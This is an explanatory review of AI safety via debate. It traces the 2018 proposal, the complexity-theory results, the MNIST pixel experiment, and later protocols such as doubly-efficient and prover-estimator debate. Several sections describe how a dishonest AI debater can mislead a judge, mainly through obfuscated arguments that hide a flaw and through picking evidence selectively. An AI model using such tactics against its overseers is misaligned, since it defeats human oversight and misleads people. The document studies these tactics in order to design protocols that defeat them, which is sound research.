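# AI Safety via Debate: The Theoretical Case of Geoffrey Irving and His Collaborators

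## The 2018 proposal and its argument from complexity theory

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The proposal is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*, and then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In 2026 he moved to Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit he helped found.

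How people can supervise a system depends on how hard the task is for them. If a person can do the task, the system can learn by imitation. If a person can only judge the result, developers can train the system on those judgments. For example, someone who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. For harder tasks, a person can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one. OpenAI's announcement of the method, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the examples of an agent that works in computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

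A second AI system could help a person judge the first one's answer by pointing out flaws in it. But the person may be unable to tell whether a criticism is valid, since it may itself be flawed, as may any criticism of it. Irving and colleagues saw debate as the natural limit of this process, with the two systems criticising each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle. Irving recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the idea grew out of Christiano's work on breaking complex questions into smaller ones that a model could answer honestly.

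### The debate game

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and these rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

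The last rule makes debate a zero-sum game, like chess or Go. The judge follows plain instructions, such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Neither debater has to defend a false position. After training, users need only the answers from step 2, not the argument.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater resigns, seeing no further statement that would change the judge's mind. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Alaska was not the best answer.

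The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing everything that bears on the choice. That line is one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and replies. Irving and colleagues reason that if both sides choose their moves well, the result is evidence about the whole tree, much as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves were sound.

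All this depends on what they call the central claim, that telling a lie in a debate is harder than exposing one. They treat it as an empirical matter that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Their best intuitive case for it comes from a game they played informally, with people in all the roles, which the honest side usually won. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice says truthfully that a certain small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to say that the green is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie to cover the first. The limit of one pixel hardly matters, because if Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel to expose her. If he doesn't, he in effect admits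 that she told the truth.

Irving and colleagues hoped that, if the central claim held, three other things would also be true. First, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Second, training could find such an equilibrium, or come close, through self-play, in which a system practises against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. Third, debaters at equilibrium would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures, since developers could otherwise choose something stronger and less safe. The mathematics in the 2018 paper is relevant to honesty at equilibrium but does little to show whether training would reach one.

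### From P to PSPACE

To analyse the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that takes a question and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. H must be fast, which in complexity theory usually means that its running time grows polynomially with the length n of its input, as n² or n³ does, rather than exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

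The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP contains those whose "yes" answers come with a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Finding a route that visits every point of a large network exactly once seems to take a very long search, but checking a proposed route is easy. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position on an n-by-n board with a cap on the number of moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* counts this among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

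Longer debates can answer questions in higher complexity classes. A judge working alone computes H(q) for a question q, and so can answer only questions in P. If one AI system supplies a certificate x, the judge can solve NP problems, which ask whether there is an x that H accepts: ∃x H(q, x). If Bob can then reply with a statement y, Alice wins only if she has an x that H accepts whatever Bob replies: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). The vacation question has this form, provided the judge can compare any two destinations, because it asks whether there is a destination that no other beats. Each further turn adds another quantifier, ∃ ("for some") on Alice's turns and ∀ ("for every") on Bob's.

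| Turns of debate | Alice can win exactly when | Class | Analogue in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| a fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

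The classes between NP and PSPACE form the polynomial hierarchy. Most theorists believe that each level contains problems that are not in the level below, but nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P. The claim that debate adds power to a fast judge therefore rests on a conjecture.

Theorem 1, the formal result of the 2018 paper, states that for any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves L. The proof is two sentences long because it relies on Stockmeyer and Meyer's 1973 result that every problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into the question of whether some quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula starts with a string of "for some" and "for every" quantifiers over true-or-false variables and ends with an ordinary logical expression.

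For any L in PSPACE, the translation supplies a fast H and a number of turns n such that the answer to q is "yes" exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) is true. Alice picks the values under ∃, Bob picks those under ∀, and H decides the winner at the end. If the formula is true, Alice can win however Bob plays, and otherwise Bob can win however Alice plays.

For example, Alice and Bob might play on the formula "for every x there is a y such that x or y is true". Bob moves first and sets x to false. Alice then sets y to true and wins, which is the correct result because the formula is true. If the formula also requires a third variable z to be true, and Bob chooses z, he sets it to false and wins. This is again correct, because the longer formula is false.

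The proof establishes completeness, meaning that a debater with a correct claim can win, and soundness, meaning that an opponent can defeat a false claim. Every later protocol in this line of work also has to provide both guarantees.

### Counting primes by argument

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. The judge cannot count them but can add small numbers and check whether a single number is prime. At each step Alice has to split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half where he says she is lying.

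| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it equals 3 × 5, and awards Bob the win. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere in the range, but she could not have removed it, because her counts for the two halves must add up to the total she has already claimed. If that total is false, at least one of the two counts is false too. If she had answered six and given the true count for each half, any choice Bob made would have led to a correct claim about a single number.

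For primes up to 2ⁿ, the game takes n splits. With n = 100, the judge checks 100 sums and tests one number, while the best counting algorithm known to Irving and colleagues would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion. The debaters must still do that computation, because Alice needs the true counts to answer honestly and Bob needs them to spot the false half. The later theory started from this requirement.

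The same halving works for a long computer simulation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about one step, which the judge runs. This method fails if the simulation involves chance, because a dishonest Alice could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible on its own while the final outcome is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left open whether a natural debate protocol exists for that case.

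Theorem 1 assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. No actual debate meets these conditions. The theorem also provides, for each problem, a judge suited to that problem. A human judge is not chosen this way, and the proof does not show that a person following written instructions will behave like the H that a given problem requires.

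Irving and colleagues described the complexity arguments as "analogies only" and did not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded that, at least in theory, what people can safely get from AI could be limited by the power of the models and developers' ability to train them, rather than by the weakness of the supervisor. The theorem supports this conclusion and removes one reason for thinking the project hopeless, but it does not address their worries about biased judges and unstable training.

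### How much the judge must read

A debate with polynomially many steps can still be too long for a person to follow. The 2018 paper noted that the PSPACE result still holds if the judge sees only a few consecutive statements at a time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) worked out how little the judge needs to read. It defined the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, from the input and the debate together, to reach the right verdict against any dishonest debater.

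Their main theorem is that the functions for which this number grows no faster than a constant times log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the algorithm also use a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length.

In the proof, the debaters carry out the judge's computation, which is represented as a circuit of m logic gates. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then either names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs or points out that the final output already favours him. Naming a gate takes log₂ m bits. The judge reads those bits, the gate's value and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ m + 3 bits, and checks that one logical step. If Alice has written every value correctly, Bob has no wrong gate to name. If the correct output is against her and she has written the opposite,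 at least one gate's value must not follow from its inputs. Since m is polynomial in n, log₂ m is at most a constant multiple of log n.

A judge cannot do much better than this. Each query has two possible answers, so a judge who makes ℓ queries can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible sequences of answers. If a function depends on all n of its input bits, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, which requires at least log₂ n queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that a judge who picks queries at random and may err a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries.

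*AI Safety via Debate* illustrates the result with an input of one million bits, for which it puts verification at around 20 queries. That figure is log₂ of a million and omits the constant factor. If the judge's circuit has n² gates, the bound from the paper's proof is about 43 queries, which is still very few for an input of this size.

The more serious reservations concern the setting. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the bound holds without it. Alice must also know every gate of the judge's circuit to write it out. Nobody has such a description of a human being, or a usable one of a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how an opaque judge would affect the bound.

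### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a meaningful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small neural network to recognise digits from a few random nonzero pixels, then froze it and used it as the judge. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

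Both players see the whole image, which is hidden from the judge. The honest player argues for the true digit, and the other must argue for a false one. They declare their digits, then take turns revealing nonzero pixels until the judge has six, or four in the shorter version. The pixels are real, so a player can mislead only by choosing which ones to show. The judge then compares its scores for the two declared digits. The experimenters ran the game on every image against all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded.

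| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

In the last column the liar makes no commitment and wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so the liar can change its story as pixels appear. The 25-point gap in the four-pixel game shows how much it matters to hold a debater to a claim. This fits the theory, because the honest side has far fewer arguments to cover when the lie is stated in advance. Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that their rules were the cause, because an honest player who could reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have ink could easily have refuted the claim.

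*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a general model of games of this type called "feature debate", in which debaters can only reveal elementary facts about the world. These debates favour the truth when there is enough time to make every relevant argument. Shorter debates often come close to this, but on some questions they reward stalling, confusing the judge or exploiting the judge's biases.

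The MNIST result is weak evidence for debate as a training method. The debaters were untrained and chose their moves by tree search, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move and full access to the judge, so the experiment approximates optimal play but doesn't test whether learning systems would reach it. The debaters also had no abilities that the judge lacked. OpenAI explained that it had replaced a difference in capabilities with a difference in knowledge, using the full image to represent information beyond human scale. The experiment therefore leaves open whether debate works when the debaters reason better than the judge. Irving returned to this question in 2024, when he told Quanta Magazine that the debaters in the first language-model experiments had an advantage in knowledge, and that other tasks, such as wiring a house, may require a different kind of advantage.

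The random-pixel baseline is also a weakness. Pixels picked by two well-informed players ought to beat random ones, and the comparison cannot separate the benefit of an opponent from the benefit of an expert choosing the evidence. A better baseline is a single adviser who picks an answer and the evidence for it. This setup, called consultancy, became the usual comparison in later debate experiments, according to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025).

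*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a rerun of the pixel game with that baseline added, using a judge that sees 4 of an image's 36 cells. On MNIST, the judge scored 60.6% when the cells were random and 99.2% when a selector picked the cells that best supported a strong classifier's answer. The second score is roughly what one honest expert could achieve without debate. The case for adding an opponent therefore depends on whether it helps when advisers are dishonest, and those results were mixed.

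A single adviser free to argue for anything misled a frozen judge more as the adviser became better at choosing evidence. The judge's accuracy held steady with debate, and at full skill debate beat the adviser by 4.8 to 22.9% across six sets of images. But debate never beat averaging the judge's opinion over many random samples of cells by more than 2.9%. Its advantage over a single adviser disappeared when the experimenters trained each judge on the kind of evidence it would face. On MNIST, judges that saw only the revealed cells reached 95.8% accuracy with one adviser and at most 92.3% with debate.

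## Debaters with limited computing power and the 2023 answer

Theorem 1 relies on debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always tell which part of a false claim is wrong. Real AI systems cannot solve every problem in PSPACE, and a debater who can't find the false part has to guess. Beth Barnes and Christiano, who worked together on debate at OpenAI, reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument that must contain a flaw somewhere, but neither side can feasibly find it. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

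### How the problem arose in debates between people

Barnes and Christiano had people play all the roles. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The team changed the rules whenever it found a trick that helped the dishonest side. For example, it countered evasive debaters by requiring each side to state explicit claims and examining one of them in the next round. None of these changes solved the problem of obfuscated arguments.

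The liar picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, and defends each point in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A whose truth nobody in the debate knows, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but identifying it requires finding out whether A is true. Splitting each of them again with a new unknown statement gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and still only one is false.

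They found they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments were also long. In two examples, around 30 claims covered less than half of the honest argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other says must be wrong somewhere. Checking a few steps does not help, because nearly all the steps of the dishonest argument are true.

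An expert may sense that an argument is suspicious, but that feeling often comes from having solved many similar problems, and the expert cannot turn it into steps a layperson could check. The evidence for this is informal. It comes from a small set of physics questions, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, it shows that the worry extends beyond artificial puzzles.

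### Hiding a factor

Factoring is a cleaner example. Barnes and Christiano used a version with two claims, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one with many intervals. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 90. Alice splits this range into eight intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.

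| Interval | Alice's claim | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 2–12, 13–23, 24–34, 35–45, 46–56, 57–67, 68–78 | no factor | no factor |
| 79–89 | no factor | contains 83 |

Both debaters can find out that she is wrong without knowing where. By Fermat's little theorem, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2^8050 by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. The calculation takes about a dozen squarings and does not reveal the factors, 83 and 97. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their example, is a more reliable version of this check.

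With 8,051, Bob can try every candidate. With RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large secret primes, there are more than 10^300 candidates. Bob knows that one of Alice's intervals contains a factor, but he can't name it without factoring the number. If he guesses, he will almost certainly pick an interval she told the truth about and lose.

Bob could instead present the primality test as his own argument. Alice could then reply, as he did, that some step must be wrong although she can't say which. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could probably see through this case, because a primality test is much simpler than a search for factors. They used it to illustrate the pattern and considered the physics arguments harder to dismiss.

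The example works only if factoring is hard, and as of late November 2026 no fast method for ordinary computers was publicly known. Rumours spread that month that Anthropic or OpenAI had one, but according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), no lab had published a factoring algorithm and nobody had shown a break of a real-size RSA key. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose blog post had fed the speculation, rejected the rumour of a practical method (EconoTimes, *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method*, 2026). In September an Anthropic researcher had used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 270-digit RSA-896, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged RSA-2048 still out of reach for such machines. The record came from coordinating computing capacity, not from a new algorithm, according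 to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Even if a fast factoring algorithm invalidated the example, the objection would stand, because the physics arguments do not depend on factoring.

The objection shrinks the set of questions that debate can settle. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. MA is NP with a checker that may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. The argument therefore has to be short enough for a debater to write down in full, whereas the original hope was that debaters could explore an exponentially large argument by visiting only a small part of it.

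### Cross-examination

The same experiments produced a tool that the later theory relies on. Dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement early on and choose its meaning later, once they knew which part was under attack. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate, what the statement meant. A dishonest debater must therefore fix all the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. People cannot be copied, so in the human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

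With unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long. But it doesn't solve the factoring example, because every copy of Alice can say that every interval is free of factors, and the copies will never contradict one another.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by requiring Alice to show all her work. Their model treats a task as a program M, which may be a list of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps are mechanical, and others call for human judgement, which the model represents as an oracle, a black box that answers one yes-or-no question at a time. If M has T steps, checking all of them takes up to T human judgements.

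The basic protocol has three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step of M, including her prediction of each human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and puts at most one question to a human. If the step is right, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

If Alice's answer is correct, she can write a true record, and Bob has no false step to point to. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must fail to follow from the entries before it. Bob runs M himself and finds the first step where his record differs from hers. The records agree up to that point, so that step must be wrong. Extra computing power does not help Alice defend a wrong answer, because it cannot make a false step pass the check.

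"Doubly-efficient" means both the honest debater and the judge do limited work. The honest debater needs little more time than running M once, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time. This makes precise the 2018 claim that telling a lie is harder than exposing one. It also rules out the factoring trick. To defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime, Alice would have to write out a search through all the possible factors, which she could never finish. An honest debater could write out a primality test, which takes only a few thousand multiplications.

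Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a contract, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Normally a lawyer would have to read the whole document to provide one training label. With the protocol, the lawyer reads only the passage in dispute, however long the contract is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed a version without cross-examination. It uses the halving method from the 2018 paper, and the judge has to read several complete snapshots of the program's memory. Cross-examination lets the judge read only the disputed step. The table gives the resources required, up to constant factors, where S is the amount of memory M uses, l is the length of a question to the oracle, and K is a measure of sensitivity explained below.

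| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full record with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Noisy judgement with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same idea to the judge's own computation, using a gate-by-gate check to measure how much a judge must read.

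During training, the debaters' questions to the oracle represent their predictions of what a person would say, and only the judge's questions go to actual people. After training, the debate still runs but no person takes part, and users trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, users could take the answer and skip the debate.

The results also cover tasks in which Alice has to produce a solution herself, such as a plan with reasons for thinking it will work. She states the solution first, and the debate then covers the steps of checking it. The time limit on the honest debater applies only once she has the solution, and the theorem does not address how she finds it.

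### When human judgement is noisy

People disagree with each other, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so a realistic oracle gives random answers. This brings back a problem that the 2018 paper left unsolved, in which a dishonest Alice picks the chance events in a simulation to suit herself. Irving and colleagues noted that fixing all the random numbers in advance would remove her choice, but doubted that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game.

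The 2023 paper takes the choice of random events away from Alice. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the record is 1, meaning "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. Cross-examination keeps either side from seeing the other's number first.
3. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the entry is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
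4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to people many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with her figure.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides it. Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 that an entry is 1, and the two debaters pick the numbers 0.62 and 0.81. These add up to 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the entry is 1. As long as one debater picks at random, the result is random too, whatever the other does. Alice can then lie only about probabilities, and Bob can have those checked.

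The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

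Small errors remain a danger, since Alice could misstate every probability by too little for anyone to notice. Suppose a plan concludes "yes" only if a thousand separate judgements are all "yes", each with probability 0.999. The true chance of a "yes" is about 37%, but if Alice rounds each 0.999 up to 1, the calculated chance becomes 100%.

Theorem 6.2, which covers noisy judgement, therefore applies only to K-Lipschitz programs. A program M is K-Lipschitz if replacing the oracle with another whose probabilities differ by at most δ on any question changes the probability that M outputs "yes" by less than K × δ. In the example, a change of 0.001 moves the output by 0.63, so K is at least 630. A plan that takes the majority of a thousand judgements, each with an 80% chance of "yes", has a K of only about 3, because those probabilities would have to shift a long way before the majority changed.

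For K-Lipschitz programs, the judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², regardless of T. The judge accepts with probability at least 3/5 if the right answer is "yes", whatever Bob does, and at most 2/5 if it is "no", whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate widens this gap. For example, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

The number of judgements is constant when K is fixed, but it is large. In the printed protocol, the judge draws 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1 and the natural logarithm, which the proof uses, that is about 20 million samples for one disputed step. The number is so high because Alice's figure has to be within 1/600 of the observed share. Hoeffding's inequality, a tighter standard bound, would reduce it to about 3.3 million. In the plan that needs a thousand "yes" answers, the formula gives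 about 8 trillion samples to check a thousand judgements. The method saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T and, with these constants, only for extremely long tasks.

The theorem also has a proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that its constants differ from the printed ones and that readers in doubt should trust the Lean version. The figure of 20 million therefore applies to the protocol as printed and is not a minimum that the theory imposes. According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version also counts only questions to the oracle as taking time, and it uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition that makes the theorem a little stronger. Irving called the paper "just a baby step" when he announced the proof in *Formalizing a theoretical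 AI safety result* (2023).

### Why the judge needs a second debater

Complexity theorists already had ways for a fast judge to check a very long computation with help from one untrusted prover. The best-known results are IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem, which shows that a judge can check a suitably encoded proof by reading three randomly chosen bits. These methods need the exact code of the computation. They rewrite it as algebra, which spreads a single mistake so widely that a few random checks are likely to catch it.

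Human judgement has no code to rewrite, so a proof has to treat it as a black box. A result relativises if it stays true when all parties have access to the same black box, whatever the box contains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not relativise, so neither can be relied on when the computation includes human judgements. The protocols for doubly-efficient debate do relativise, because the judge only queries the black box.

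For example, suppose a single prover claims that people would answer "yes" to each of a million questions, and this is false for exactly one. A judge who checks 100 questions at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the exception. A rival debater who can predict the answers can point to the exception, so the judge needs to check only that question.

### What the protocol costs

The main drawback is that Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice. In software engineering, it would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a 2020 comment on *Debate update*, a reader had similarly suggested that both sides write out their full arguments before the debate. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough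 to write down, which means MA and not PSPACE. The 2023 theorems make that option rigorous and keep the human effort low, but they do not extend it to PSPACE.

The full argument for an answer may be far longer than the computation the model used to reach it. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. Justifying a shortcut to a person might take as many steps as there are items in that data. If a model needs a million steps and each takes another million to justify, the full argument has a trillion steps.

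Bob may know that one of Alice's million steps is false without knowing which. Having her justify only the step he disputes would cut the work to about two million steps, but it would bring back the obfuscated arguments problem in such cases. Brown-Cohen and Irving explored letting Bob test Alice with planted problems. In the factoring case, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product, to show that she can't tell which intervals contain factors. But they found problems for which nobody can feasibly make such a test, so the idea does not work in general.

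The protocol also requires debaters who can predict human judgement very well. In the model, Alice and Bob consult the same oracle as the judge. Actual systems would have to rely on what they learned in training, and a Bob who predicts badly may object to a correct step and lose. In the proof for noisy judgement with K = 1, an honest Alice states every probability to within 1/1,200. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether the protocol would still work if debaters had only an approximate oracle, and what happens when the human answers are wrong. The theorem allows for random variation between answers but treats the oracle's probabilities as the truth, so if most people make the same mistake about a question, Alice has to predict that mistake to win.

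## Prover-estimator debate and the limits of stable arguments

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments only if Alice writes out her whole argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive debate, in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and the debaters pursue only one of them. In their version, Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to identify the false one. If neither debater can locate the flaw, Alice cannot show that his probabilities are wrong, so she gains nothing by hiding it. The paper appeared in June 2025, and a version with a corrected main theorem followed in July 2026.

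### One debate, step by step

Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. In the corrected version, a debate with d rounds works like this:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw turns his probability into a "yes" or a "no", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
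3. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule that everyone accepts in advance, such as "most of these must be true", determines what the subclaims imply for the claim.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the marks into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false). If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse. "About right" pays nothing.
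6. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. After d rounds, a human judges the claim that is left, and this judgement replaces the verdict in step 5.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how sensitive Alice's arguments may be. With ρ = 3 and five rounds, Alice can earn at most 1/729 in step 1, 1/243 on her first bet and 1 on her last.

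Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which, as in the factoring example. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, and a human then judges whether the subclaim is true. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Her average gain is also zero if she says that 0.9 is too high. To do better, she would have to know something about which subclaim is false that Bob's probabilities don't already reflect.

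Bob's figures must also agree with his view that the main claim is false. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent, they would all be true with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Step 4 therefore lets his probabilities depend on earlier subclaims. He gives the first subclaim 0.9, the second 8/9 if the first is true, and so on, down to 0 for the tenth if the other nine are true. Each subclaim still has an overall probability of 0.9, but the ten are never all true.

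### The two guarantees

Write A(x) for Alice's answer to question x, L(x) for the right answer, V for Alice's total reward and E for an average.

Completeness covers an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim that comes up and whose arguments are stable, in a sense explained below. On all but a small share of questions, she earns on average at least a fixed amount, whatever Bob does:

E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

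Soundness covers every other Alice. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob who holds her average reward over all questions to

E[V] < Pr[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. So if Alice is right on 70% of questions, she earns at most 70% of the honest reward, plus η.

Completeness works because the stakes grow each round. Suppose ρ is 3 and Bob's probability for a claim is off by 0.6. To make his next estimates agree with it, he must be off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim, and Alice pursues the one where he is furthest off. He can hide that error with one of about 0.07 in the next round, and so on. But each time his error shrinks to a third, the stakes triple, so hiding the error doesn't reduce his penalty. In the last round a human decides, so he can no longer hide it.

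To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix Alice's strategy and build a Bob to match it. He starts by giving equal probability to each of the 2^q patterns of true and false subclaims. They then look for a test, built from Alice's own abilities, that can distinguish his probabilities from the truth on average. For example, a test might detect that the subclaims Alice chooses to pursue are true more often than Bob's probabilities imply. Whenever a test succeeds, they adjust his probabilities to reduce the discrepancy. This is online gradient descent, a standard method of making small successive corrections, and known bounds limit how many corrections it needs. Once no test succeeds, Alice cannot profit much from her bets, because a profitable way of betting would itself be a successful test.

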